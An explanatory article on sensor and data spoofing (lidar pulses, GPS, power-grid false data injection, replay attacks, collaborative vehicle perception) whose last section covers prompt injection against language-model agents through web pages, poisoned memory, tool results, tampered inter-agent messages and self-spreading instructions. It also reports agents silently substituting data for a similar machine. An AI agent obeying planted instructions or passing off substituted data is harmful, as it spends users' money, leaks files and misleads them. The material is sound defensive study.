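The simplest attack detects the lidar's pulse and sends one back, but it cannot make an object appear closer than the attacker. If the attacker is 30 metres away, the lidar's pulse takes 100 nanoseconds to reach them and the reply takes another 100 to return. To make an object appear at 10 metres, they would have to fire 33 nanoseconds before the lidar does, so they would have to predict when it will fire.

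Early lidars fired in a fixed sequence, which let attackers time laser pulses to create false points. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Xiao and colleagues used a light detector to synchronise their laser with one of these lidars. They found that false points alone had limited effect on the object-recognition software, so they computed patterns of points to exploit weaknesses in its neural network.

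To find out whether attackers could reproduce such patterns on other lidars, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. With better equipment they could place more than 6,000 false points, compared with about 200 in earlier work, but they could draw a chosen shape on only one, an older model. Many newer lidars randomly vary the time between laser pulses. If the attacker's timing is wrong by 100 nanoseconds, a point lands 15 metres from its intended place, so points meant to form a false car end up scattered.

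Firing lidar pulses at random times did not stop attackers from hiding real objects. Sato and colleagues flooded the lidar with rapid pulses, without trying to predict when it would fire. If a lidar accepts echoes for 1,333 nanoseconds after each shot, long enough for an echo from 200 metres, and a false pulse arrives every 300 nanoseconds, four or five false pulses fall within that time. The lidar may record one of them instead of the weaker genuine echo. The points that would have shown a pedestrian then appear at random distances.

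Some lidars fire two pulses with a varying interval between them and accept only echoes with the same interval, a method called pulse fingerprinting. Manufacturers introduced it to keep nearby lidars from interfering with each other, but it also makes it harder to flood the sensor with false pulses. The receiver has to tolerate a small timing error, w, in either direction, so if false pulses arrive no more than 2w apart, some pair will always have an acceptable interval. But a laser that fires this fast overheats and loses power, so the defence still has some practical value. A fingerprint with more pulses would be harder to match by accident, but eye safety limits the total laser power, and each extra pulse uses some of it.

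### Attacks on moving vehicles

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested the flooding attack on a private road. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, while roadside equipment tracked the lidar from up to 110 metres away. The researchers also adapted the attack to fingerprinted lidars. They used the scan pattern to fire the laser only when the lidar was pointing in the right direction, which gave the laser time to cool.

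| Distance to the pedestrian | First lidar: detected without attack | First lidar: attack success at 60 km/h | Fingerprinted lidar: detected without attack | Fingerprinted lidar: attack success at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

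The result for the first lidar is strong evidence that the attack works at speed, because the detector nearly always found the pedestrian when there was no attack. The researchers give the braking distance at 60 km/h as 20 metres, excluding the driver's reaction time, so a car that first detects someone 20 metres away may not stop in time.

The fingerprinted lidar's results are much harder to interpret because, at 20 to 30 metres, its detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack. If a "success" is any frame in which the detector missed the pedestrian, the attack made no measurable difference at that distance. The attack equipment also sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's own pulses, which it needed in order to time the adapted attack.

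The researchers tested complete self-driving software only at low speeds and with an older lidar. The vehicle drove into an inflatable car hidden by the attack at up to 5 km/h, and it stopped for a nonexistent wall while travelling at 15 km/h. They did not test an attack at road speed on software that controlled the brakes.

Newer defences make the fingerprint harder to imitate or try to recover the scene. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a prototype chip that varies both the strength and the timing of the pulses. On measured data, the method protected 73% of the points under attack, but the remaining 27% could still matter if they included a pedestrian. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) proposes rebuilding the scene from the complete light signal,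 because a flooding attack leaves the points almost random.

A lidar can also accept light from a narrower range of directions, which leaves an attacker fewer places to aim from. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) notes that the car would then need more lidars to cover every direction, which is expensive.

### How a false satellite signal captures a receiver

Satellite positioning also depends on timing. Each satellite broadcasts a repeating code and the time of transmission. The receiver produces a copy of the code and shifts it until it lines up with the incoming signal, which gives the travel time. For each satellite i, the measured distance is

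ρᵢ = ‖x − sᵢ‖ + cb

where x is the receiver's position, sᵢ the satellite's position and b the error of the receiver's clock. The three coordinates and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometres above the Earth, and signal strength falls with the square of the distance. Assuming similar antennas, a transmitter one kilometre away needs about one 400-millionth of a satellite's power to produce an equally strong signal. The codes of ordinary civilian signals are public, so an attacker can copy them.

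A careful attacker begins with false signals that line up with the real ones but are slightly stronger. The receiver locks on to the stronger signals, and the attacker gradually changes their timing. Delaying every signal equally changes only the calculated clock error b, so the delays must differ between satellites to move the calculated position. A difference of one microsecond corresponds to 300 metres. A cruder attacker drowns out the satellites with noise (jamming) until the receiver loses them, then sends strong false signals when the receiver searches again.

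In June 2017, ships off the Russian port of Novorossiysk appeared on their own receivers to be at an airport on land, apparently because of spoofing. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah, and maritime analysts suspected interference because its reported position had jumped. Jamming can also disrupt transport without producing a false position. In April 2024 Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month after jamming forced two aircraft to turn back from the airport, whose landing procedures relied on GPS.

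A receiver can look for unusually strong signals, but a careful attacker's signals need to be only slightly stronger than the real ones. A better test is to check how signal strength changes as the receiver moves. If an aircraft halves its distance to a transmitter on the ground, the false signals become four times as strong, while those from real satellites hardly change.

Direction is harder to imitate than strength. Real satellites are spread across the sky, whereas one transmitter sends all its false signals from the same place. Two antennas a distance a apart receive a signal with a phase difference of

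Δφ = 360° × (a / λ) × sin θ

where λ is the wavelength, 19 centimetres for the main GPS signal, and θ is the signal's angle from the line at right angles to the pair. With antennas 9.5 centimetres apart, a signal from directly overhead has a phase difference of 0° and one at 30° along the line of the antennas has a difference of 90°. If all the supposed satellites show the same difference, they probably come from one transmitter. An attacker could use several transmitters in different places, but would have to coordinate them closely. Some satellites also authenticate their signals, as a later section explains.

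### When comparing sensors fails

A car or ship can compare its satellite position with another estimate, for example from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. These sensors receive no outside signal that a radio transmitter could imitate. The difficulty lies in how the system combines the two positions. A standard method gives each estimate a weight that depends on its typical error σ:

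x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose the satellite position has a typical error of 1 metre and the inertial estimate has one of 10 metres. If a false signal moves the satellite position by 50 metres, the combined position moves by 49.5 metres. The inertial sensor provides almost no protection because the system gives the satellite position a hundred times as much weight.

A navigation system can compare its satellite and inertial position estimates before combining them, and a limit of 30 metres on the difference would expose a sudden jump larger than that. But many systems regularly correct the inertial estimate using the combined position. If the system does this every second and the false satellite position drifts by one metre per second, the two estimates never differ by much more than a metre. After ten minutes, the vehicle could be 600 metres from its calculated position.

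A separate inertial estimate without these corrections would reveal the drift, but only for a while. An error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration adds up to 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten (½at²). The false drift of 60 metres after the first minute would be noticeable because it is larger than the 18-metre error. At a tenth of that speed, the drift would be 6 metres and would go unnoticed.

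Inertial sensors can also help detect lidar spoofing. Many robots find their position by matching lidar scans with one another or with a map, and false points can shift the match. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack of this kind on a robot travelling a long distance. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues extended the attack to places with many distinctive features, such as city streets, where earlier attacks often failed. They also report that they detected the attacks and reduced the position error by comparing the lidar results with movement measured by inertial sensors.

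When a camera and a lidar disagree about whether there is an obstacle, the system has to decide what to do. If it brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to deceive both to hide a car, but can cause an unnecessary stop by deceiving one. If it brakes only when both report one, the attacker can hide a car by deceiving a single sensor. Köhler and colleagues point out that it is hard to determine which sensor is wrong. A third sensor allows a majority vote, which fails if the attacker deceives two.

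Adding more sensors of the same type may protect a car less than expected. According to Sato and colleagues' road study, lidars on one car often cover different areas to avoid interfering with each other, so a particular pedestrian may be in only one lidar's view. An attacker could also use several spoofing devices.

Different types of sensors can also share a weakness. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports that electromagnetic interference can disrupt a lidar's receiving circuit and other internal parts, much as it disrupts a camera's cable. Making a camera and a lidar report the same imaginary car in the same place would be difficult. Hiding a real car from both is easier, because the false readings don't have to match as long as neither contains the car.

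Flooding a lidar leaves a distinctive random pattern, so the system can often detect the attack even if it cannot recover the missing objects. Sato and colleagues recommend that the vehicle then slow down, as human drivers should when they cannot see clearly.

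## False reports from power meters and cooperating vehicles

An electricity grid's control room receives readings from hundreds of meters, and some experimental cars receive lidar data from nearby cars. Both can reject a report that disagrees with the others. This protects them from broken equipment and from an attacker who carelessly changes one report, but not from false reports that agree with one another.

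### Estimating the state of a grid

Grid operators need to know how much power each line carries so that they can prevent overloads. Meters at substations measure it, but every meter has a small error and some fail. Control rooms therefore use state estimation, a calculation that finds the grid conditions that best fit all the readings together. A common simplified version treats each reading as a weighted sum of the unknown conditions plus an error:

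z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown quantities (usually voltage angles, which determine how power flows between places), and e is the list of meter errors. The matrix H has one row for each meter, and its entries depend on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. The readings normally far outnumber the unknowns.

The best estimate, x̂, minimises the weighted sum of the squared differences between the actual readings and the readings that x̂ would produce:

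x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W gives more weight to accurate meters. The remaining differences, r = z − Hx̂, are called residuals. The control room raises an alarm if their combined size, ‖r‖ = √(Σ rᵢ²), exceeds a threshold τ.

Consider a substation with three equally accurate meters. One measures the power arriving (x₁), one the power leaving on another line (x₂), and one the power that local customers use (x₁ − x₂). The true values are 5, 3 and 2 megawatts. For these meters, the formula becomes

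x̂₁ = (2z₁ + z₂ + z₃) / 3

x̂₂ = (z₁ + 2z₂ − z₃) / 3

Unaltered readings give estimates of 5 and 3, with no residual. If an attacker raises only the first reading to 6, the estimates become 5.67 and 3.33. Those estimates imply readings of 5.67, 3.33 and 2.33 on the three meters, so each reported reading is off by 0.33 and the residual has a length of √(3 × 0.33²) = 0.58.

Whether this raises an alarm depends on the meters' normal errors. If the typical error is 0.1 megawatts, untampered readings produce a residual above 0.26 megawatts only 1% of the time, so a threshold of 0.26 would catch the attack. A control room that ran this test once a minute would also have about 14 false alarms a day.

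### False readings that fit

Suppose the attacker also raises the third reading, so that the meters show 6, 3 and 3. The estimates are exactly 6 and 3, and the residual is zero. The control room operators conclude that an extra megawatt is arriving and that customers are using it.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the same trick works on a grid of any size. They had first described it at a conference in 2009. The attacker picks any list of errors c to introduce into the estimate and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

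x̂ₐ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH cancels to leave c unchanged. The new residual is

rₐ = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

The estimate is wrong by c, but the residual is the same as before the attack. In the substation example, c = (1, 0) and Hc = (1, 0, 1), so the attacker had to raise the first and third readings together.

Existing methods for finding several related bad readings at once did not help, because they first used the residual test to decide whether any readings were bad.

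An attacker who cannot make the readings fit perfectly can still exploit the tolerance for meter error. If the other readings were exact, an attacker who controlled only the first meter in the example could raise its reading by up to 0.45 megawatts before the residual reached 0.26. This would shift the estimate of x₁ by 0.30. Liu and colleagues proved that such errors have an upper limit, whereas errors of the form Hc can be as large as the attacker likes.

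### What the attacker must know and control

The attacker needs to know H, which means knowing the layout of the grid and the properties of its lines. Maintenance and breakdowns change the layout often, and normally only the control centre has the current version. The attacker also has to alter the readings, either at the meters or before the control centre uses them. Many meters are inside guarded substations.

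Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on five standard test grids. The largest has 1,122 meters and 300 buses, which are the points where lines meet. In every grid, an attacker free to choose the meters needed only four to introduce some error. Four can be enough because the voltage angle of a bus at the end of a single line affects only four readings: the flow at each end of that line and the power entering or leaving the grid at each of the two buses it connects. On the largest grid, the attacker needed ten meters in most cases to introduce a chosen error into one particular unknown.

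Controlling a random set of meters is much less useful. With 30% of the meters, the attacker could construct some undetectable attack about 60% of the time on the 300-bus grid, but only about 10% of the time on a 118-bus grid. Success is certain only with more than m − n meters, which on the 300-bus grid means at least 823 of the 1,122.

All of these results come from the simplified model. Real power flows follow nonlinear equations, and the simplification becomes less accurate on large grids, so readings that fit the simplified model perfectly may not fit a more exact one. Liu and colleagues also point out that people usually take part in decisions, and an experienced operator might notice something wrong.

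### Protecting meters and changing the grid

The equation a = Hc shows which meters to protect. If the attacker cannot alter a reading, its entry in Hc must be zero. If the protected readings are enough to calculate all n unknowns, any nonzero error c would require changing at least one protected reading, so no undetectable attack exists.

Protecting any two of the three meters in the substation achieves this. On the 300-bus grid, at least 300 well-chosen meters out of 1,122 would need protection. Protecting fewer meters still blocks some attacks and forces the attacker to use more meters for others. The protection has to cover each reading all the way to the control centre, because a locked cabinet doesn't protect data on the network.

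Operators can also make H harder to know. Some grids have devices that alter the electrical properties of a line. In moving target defence, an operator changes the settings of these devices at unpredictable times. For example, three lines in a ring might be set so that the flow from A to C always equals the flow from A to B plus the flow from B to C. An attacker who adds 1 megawatt to the readings for A to B and A to C preserves that equality. But if the operator has secretly changed the direct line from A to C so that it carries only 80% of the sum, its reading should have risen by only 0.8 megawatts, leaving a mismatch of 0.2 megawatts.

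In this example the mismatch produces a residual of only 0.13, below the threshold of 0.26. The change of settings would expose a false increase of about 2 megawatts, but not an increase of 1 megawatt. It would also fail to expose the four-meter attack on a bus at the end of a single line, because the four readings there change in fixed proportion to one another whatever the line's setting. An attacker who watches the readings for long enough may also learn the new H, so the operator has to keep changing it. *ROAM* (2026) proposes adapting the changes with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

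### Learned detectors

The residual test uses the readings from one moment. A neural network trained on past readings can also check whether the estimated conditions are normal for the time of day and follow plausibly from the previous ones. For example, 6 megawatts might be strange for a Sunday night even though all three meters agree. To avoid detection, the attacker has to introduce smaller errors or build them up gradually.

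*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) describes an attack intended to cause large errors while the readings still look normal. One network learns from past readings how power flows respond to voltages, so the attacker doesn't need complete knowledge of the grid. It alters only the readings that the attacker controls. To make the altered readings more realistic, it is trained against a second network, which is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

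The researchers tested the attack on the full nonlinear model, against conventional residual tests and ten learned detectors. They scored each attack on a combination of how well it avoids detection and how much it damages the estimate. The new attack scored 18.69% on average, and the best competing attack scored 5.61%. These scores rank the attacks but do not measure how often one would deceive a control room. The researchers did not tune the attack to any particular detector, so the test may understate what an attacker with a copy of the detector could do.

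Defenders are now looking for traces that such networks leave. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) uses the fact that generated readings can lack the natural noise of real meters. This should work better against attackers who replace readings with invented ones than against the attack Liu and colleagues described, which adds Hc to genuine readings and so keeps all their noise. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) addresses the practical problem that a detector trained on one grid layout may stop working when an operator switches a line off.

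### Replaying normal readings

An attacker who knows nothing about H can still replay readings from normal operation, which agree with one another because they were once true. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It recorded normal sensor readings and replayed them to the plant's operators while it made the equipment run dangerously. Stuxnet also altered the software of the machines' controllers.

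*Secure control against replay attacks* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2009) shows when replaying recorded readings succeeds against an automatic control system that is running steadily. Such a system predicts each reading from its previous estimate and its own commands, then compares the prediction with the reading it receives. At the start of a replay, the predictions may not match the recording. But the system corrects its estimate after each reading, so the estimate may soon follow the recording instead of the real plant.

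Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, give the condition in terms of the matrix

M = (A + BL)(I − KC)

A describes how the plant changes by itself, B how commands affect it, and C what the sensors measure. L is the rule that turns estimates into commands, K is the weight the system gives to new readings, and I is the identity matrix. If repeatedly multiplying by M shrinks any mismatch towards zero, the detector eventually raises alarms no more often than without an attack. For a system described by a single number, with M = 0.2, a mismatch of 10 shrinks to 2, then 0.4, then 0.08. If M makes the mismatch grow instead, the detector is eventually certain to catch the replay.

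### A secret signal in the controls

Mo and Sinopoli defend against replayed recordings by adding a small random signal to the commands and checking the readings for its effect. An old recording contains the effect of an earlier signal, so it doesn't match the current one. A bank's app can use a similar check when it shines random colours on a customer's face.

Suppose that opening a valve a little further raises the next pressure reading by the same amount, and that predictions are normally off by about 1 unit because of noise. The operator adds a random change with a typical size of 0.5 to each command. In normal operation, the system knows what it added and allows for it, so the average squared error stays at 1. In a replay, the reading contains an old random change and the prediction contains a new one. Each adds 0.5² to the average squared error, which rises to

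1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5

This difference is too small to detect from a few readings. With a false alarm rate of 1%, a test on 100 readings would detect the replay about 74% of the time, and a test on 200 readings about 96% of the time. Liu, Mo and Johansson also describe a more sensitive test that uses the exact sequence the operator sent instead of only the size of the errors.

The signal makes control less accurate, since the valve is no longer always in its best position. In the basic scheme, both the loss of performance and the rise in the squared error are proportional to the variance of the signal. An operator with several controls can vary them in the combination that makes attacks easiest to detect for a given loss of performance. Another approach leaves the commands alone and has each sensor transform its readings in a way that the receiver can reverse, which doesn't reduce performance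 while there is no attack.

The secret signal fails if the attacker can read the commands and knows how the plant responds to them. In the valve example, the attacker would subtract yesterday's random changes from the recording and add today's. Liu, Mo and Johansson report that Rubio-Hernán and colleagues found that the original scheme could not detect such attackers, and proposed using several signals instead of one. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues show in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that only observing the readings can be ineffective against an attacker who knows the system and has access to some of its inputs and outputs. They recommend that the defender make changes the attacker cannot predict.

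### Cars that share what they see

A lorry blocks a car's lidar, but another car on the far side may have a clear view. In collaborative perception, nearby cars send one another sensor data, and each car combines it into one picture. They can share raw lidar points, the partly processed output of a neural network, or a finished list of objects and their positions.

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) studied an attacker who controls one of the participating cars. The attacker sends false data, so this attack requires no roadside equipment, unlike laser attacks on a car's own lidar.

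If the cars share raw points, the attacker places a digital model of a car at the chosen spot, calculates where the attacker's own laser beams would have hit it, and moves the points there. To remove a real object, the attacker covers it with points from a shape computed so that the recognition software does not classify it as anything. Replacing the object with bare road worked only 5% of the time, presumably because the other cars' points still showed the object.

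If the cars share partly processed data, the attacker needs a copy of the recognition network, which every participant has. The attacker calculates a change that raises or lowers the network's confidence that there is an object at one spot. A lidar typically produces a new scan every tenth of a second, so the attacker prepares each change using the previous scan and shifts it to fit the next one.

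The researchers simulated 300 attacks of each kind, with three to five cars in each scene.

| What the cars share | Fake object created | Real object removed | Creation attacks detected | Removal attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points | 86.0% | 87.3% | 83.8% | 81.2% |
| Partly processed data | 90.0% | 99.3% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| Lists of objects | 98.7% | 0.3% | 80.8% | not tested |

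The creation rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers counted any overlap between a detected object and the chosen place as a success. When cars share lists of objects, an attacker can create a fake object simply by adding it to the list. Removing a real one, such as a pedestrian, almost never works, because an honest car's list still includes it. Sharing lists therefore protects better against hidden objects than sharing raw data does, but it is somewhat less accurate.

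When a tenth of all messages failed to arrive, the attacks' success rates fell by 10 to 20 percentage points but stayed above 60%.

For the road tests, the researchers drove three cars with lidars around Mcity, a mock town for vehicle research at the University of Michigan, and recorded eight dangerous situations. They ran the attacks on the recordings, using real self-driving software to make the driving decisions. In one attack, a car was turning right at a green light while the attacker's car waited on another road. A fake vehicle appeared in 76% of the frames over five seconds, and the software stopped the turning car to let it pass. In another, the attacker hid an approaching vehicle from a car that was pulling out of a parking place. The vehicle reappeared in the last five frames, too late for the software to avoid a collision. The attacks worked on real sensor data, but they didn't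 make any car on the road brake or crash.

### Comparing maps of free and occupied space

Detectors designed for laser attacks look for physically impossible lidar points, such as points behind a solid surface. An attacker can avoid creating such points by calculating realistic ones. Zhang and colleagues tested one of these detectors against an attack that did this and found that the detector did little better than chance, while the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

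Their own defence compares what different cars see. Each car divides the road around it into free, occupied and unknown space. An area counts as free if the lidar sees bare road there with nothing in the way. The cars exchange these maps, and each one makes two comparisons:

- If one car marks a place as free and another marks it as occupied, at least one of them is wrong.
- If the combined picture contains an object in free space, or no object in occupied space, somebody may have created or removed one.

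An attacker can avoid the first conflict by sending a false map that agrees with everyone else's. The second comparison still detects the attack, because the attack has to change the combined picture, and that change conflicts with the genuine maps. The attacker could instead send a map full of conflicts so that the other cars discard the disputed areas. But each car treats its own sensor data as reliable, so a map that conflicts with that data exposes the attacker.

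According to the paper's summary, this method detects 91.5% of attacks with a false positive rate of 3%. The detailed results show lower detection rates, between 81% and 84% for each type of attack, so about one attack in six went undetected. False positive rates were between 2.0% and 5.6%. The false positive rate was about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians, because a small error in a map matters more when the object is small.

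In the recorded road situations, the warning came at least 1.5 seconds before the collision or emergency stop. A car at 60 km/h travels 25 metres in that time. Sato and colleagues gave a braking distance of 20 metres for this speed, so the car could stop in time if it began to brake within about 0.3 seconds of the warning. The car also has to decide whether to rely on the combined picture or the maps, so a warning alone is not enough.

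### Certificates and blind spots

Security standards for connected cars require each car to sign its messages, with a certificate showing that it is enrolled. This blocks outsiders, but an attacker who owns an enrolled car can change the data before the car signs them, so the false message still has a valid signature. Signing the data inside tamper-resistant hardware would make this harder, and a later section explains what such hardware can prove.

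Comparing maps also requires at least one honest car that can see the place in question. In the simulations, maps from honest cars covered 95.6% of the space within 30 metres of the car under attack and 99.9% within 10 metres. Coverage would be lower on a quiet road with only one other car.

The remaining gaps matter more than their size suggests, because cars share data to learn about places they cannot see. If only one car can see behind a parked lorry, no other car can check its report. A rule that rejects every unconfirmed report would lose much of the benefit of sharing. Instead, a car could slow down when a single source reports a pedestrian, but not proceed just because a single source reports an empty road. As with a camera and a lidar that disagree, the drawback is that an attacker can cause unnecessary braking.

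Majority voting fails if most of the cars that can see a place are dishonest. The attacker can also send false data to one victim and accurate data to every other car, so the others have no reason to vote against the attacker.

### Identifying the dishonest car

Several newer defences try to identify and exclude dishonest participants. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) criticises earlier methods for checking participants one at a time, which takes too much computation. Testing groups can be faster. A car can compare its own view with a picture that includes data from half of the others and look for suspicious differences. With eight participants and one liar, three such tests are enough to find the liar, while individual checks might take seven. However, an honest car also changes the picture when it reports something the first car can't see.

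*All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) makes no assumption that any of the other cars is honest and uses Bayesian inference, which updates a probability as evidence arrives. Suppose a car initially gives another a 10% chance of being dishonest. If honest cars contradict its own sensors in 3% of scans and dishonest ones in 80%, a single contradiction raises the probability to 75%:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.03) = 0.75

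A second, independent contradiction raises it to 99%. But contradictions are not always independent. An honest car with a badly calibrated position sensor might contradict its neighbours in every scan. An attacker can also send accurate data for weeks to build trust, then lie only once, about a place that nobody else can see.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack that shifts the apparent position and direction of objects while avoiding anomaly detection. The attacker watches the traffic, predicts what the other cars will do and times a sequence of false data to cause a dangerous manoeuvre. The researchers propose a defence that checks individual objects, which they report is better at detecting small, local changes. They recommend testing defences on the whole system, including how the car drives, because a small shift in another car's apparent position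 may matter little on an empty road but cause a crash at a junction.

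## False messages to and between language-model agents

An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example to search the web, read email or buy things. Agents receive ordinary sentences, so a false message to an agent can contain a false fact, a false order or both. An attacker's car can send other cars false lidar data but not orders, because its messages have a fixed format that doesn't allow them.

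### One text for everything the agent receives

A language model writes its output piece by piece. The probability of each piece depends on all the text before it:

P(next piece | developer's rules, user's request, tool results, web pages, stored notes, messages from other agents)

Software joins these parts into a single text and adds markers to show where each one begins. An ordinary program keeps a price in a field for numbers and never runs it as a command. A language model has no such barrier. Training has made it likely to follow text in the user's part and to treat text in a tool result as information, but the computer does not enforce this distinction.

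Prompt injection exploits this weakness by giving the model text disguised as a legitimate instruction. This section is mainly about indirect prompt injection, in which the text arrives in data that the agent reads while working for an honest user.

### An altered price list

Suppose an office asks its purchasing agent to order 40 boxes of paper from the cheapest supplier on a price list. Supplier A charges €20 a box and supplier B charges €24, so the agent should order from A for €800.

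In the first version of the attack, somebody changes A's price on the list to €26. The agent still does what the office asked, but because it relies on the false price, it now orders from B and the office pays €960.

In the second version, the prices are correct, but the attacker adds a line worded like a notice from the office manager. It says that this month's order is 400 boxes from B. If the agent treats the line as an instruction, it spends €9,600.

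The false instruction can lead to any action that the agent's tools allow, including actions unrelated to paper, whereas the false price can affect only decisions that depend on the price. However, somebody will notice 400 boxes in the corridor, but the office may never find out that it overpaid by €160.

The line between facts and instructions is less clear when the user leaves decisions to a document. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides tasks into three groups. The user may specify the action and all its details, specify the action but leave details such as the amount to a file, or ask the agent to carry out whatever is on a to-do list. A to-do list is supposed to contain instructions, so a false entry may not look out of place. Against a small OpenAI model from 2024 with no defence, a standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the user left the action open, compared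 with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two groups.

### Web pages, documents and memory

An attacker can most easily get a false message to an agent by putting it in content that anyone can write, such as a hotel review, an email or a web page. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent or even to know what its user will ask.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports that indirect prompt injections are already on the public web, and examines how common they are and what the people who write them want. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. A month later, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. These reports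 are good evidence of attempts, but measuring the damage would also require knowing how many agents read the text and followed it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four teams showed four different attacks on agents within ten days in July 2026, one of them through poisoned memory. Many agents save notes for later sessions. If an agent copies a false instruction into its notes, it may read the instruction again long after the original web page has gone, and the instruction then appears to come from the agent's own records.

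*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes instructions that survive a restart because the agent automatically loads the file containing them. The researchers conclude that reading can be more dangerous than writing in such systems. In conventional software, reading a hostile file does no harm unless the program runs it or has a flaw, but an agent may act on the contents as soon as it reads them.

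### Tool descriptions and results

Every tool comes with a description of what it does and what information it needs. The agent uses these descriptions to choose a tool, so a false one can mislead it before it has called any tool. Many defences assume that the descriptions are trustworthy, so the operator has to check them when installing a tool and again whenever the supplier changes them.

A tool can also return a false result, which can do harm even without containing an instruction. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, for example, an attacker can change the account number on the bill without changing the task.

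An agent can easily accept the wrong data, even when no one intends to deceive it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested agents that passed requests for industrial data to specialised agents. When a specialised agent could not find data for the requested machine or period, it sometimes returned data for a similar one, and the requesting agent could then continue without detecting the substitution. A hostile tool could deliberately make the same substitution using only genuine data.

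### The agent in the middle

Developers often divide a job among several agents that send one another messages. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can read and alter the messages going to one agent. The attacker knows the agents' task but controls none of them and does not know how they are connected or which models they use. A separate language model writes the false messages, adjusting them as the conversation develops.

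The researchers built systems with two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel (which has no connection with the CaMeL defence described later). They connected the agents in four ways:

- In a chain, each of three agents passes its work to the next.
- In a tree, two pairs of agents each discuss the task and report to a parent, and the two parents then agree on an answer.
- In a complete network, three agents all talk to one another.
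- In a random network, the connections among four agents change with every task.

The attacker tried to make the system either produce a particular wrong output or refuse to work. The wrong output was a changed answer to a multiple-choice question or a computer program with an extra function that scanned the names of the user's files. The table shows success rates for AutoGen with biology questions and one set of programming tasks. The paper gives contradictory figures for the tree and the complete network in Camel.

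| Structure | Biology: answer changed | Programming: function added | Biology: work refused | Programming: work refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.1% | 96.9% | 96.3% | 85.9% |
| Tree | 40.7% | 90.5% | 93.7% | 74.1% |
| Complete | 43.9% | 92.4% | 94.9% | 87.8% |
| Random | 51.5% | 76.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% |

A chain is weak because downstream agents have not seen the original message. In the other structures, honest agents can object to a wrong answer. They objected much less to the extra function, probably because the program still worked.

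The protection also depends on which agent the attacker targets. In the complete network, the attacker changed the biology answers 43.9% of the time by altering messages to the second agent to speak, and 95.3% of the time by altering messages to the third and last. In the tree, the rate was 40.7% when the target was one of the lower agents and 67.4% when it was a parent. Wording also mattered, and the least persuasive false messages changed the answer in only 13.6% of cases in the complete network.

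The biology result is limited evidence that an attacker can convince agents of a plausible falsehood. The questions had four options, A to D, and the attacker tried to shift the answer by four letters, for example from A to E. No agent would choose E by accident, so the successes were not luck, but a simple program that accepted only the letters A to D would have blocked all of them.

He and colleagues also attacked two systems that imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as manager and programmer. In MetaGPT, whose agents work in a chain, the attack succeeded in 76% to 100% of cases. In ChatDev, it succeeded in 45% to 69% of cases through the technical director or the programmer, but never through the two senior managers. The researchers point out that ChatDev specifies the goal and expected output of each phase. An agent whose job in a phase is to choose a programming language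 has little opportunity to add a harmful function.

### Messages that copy themselves

A false instruction can include a request to pass it on. *Prompt Infection* (2024) describes how one contaminated document can start such a chain. The first agent to read it repeats the instruction in its own output, the next agent reads that output, and so on. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the results. The instruction spread faster when all agents could see a shared message history, and in networks without a central agent the number of affected agents followed a logistic curve:

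I(t) = N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−βt))

N is the number of agents, I(t) is the number affected after t rounds, starting from one, and β is the rate of spread. For 100 agents and β = 1, 17 agents are affected after three rounds, 60 after five and 97 after eight. A filter that halves β reduces the number after five rounds to 11, but the number still reaches 97 after sixteen. An imperfect filter therefore doesn't stop the spread by itself, but it gives the operator time to intervene.

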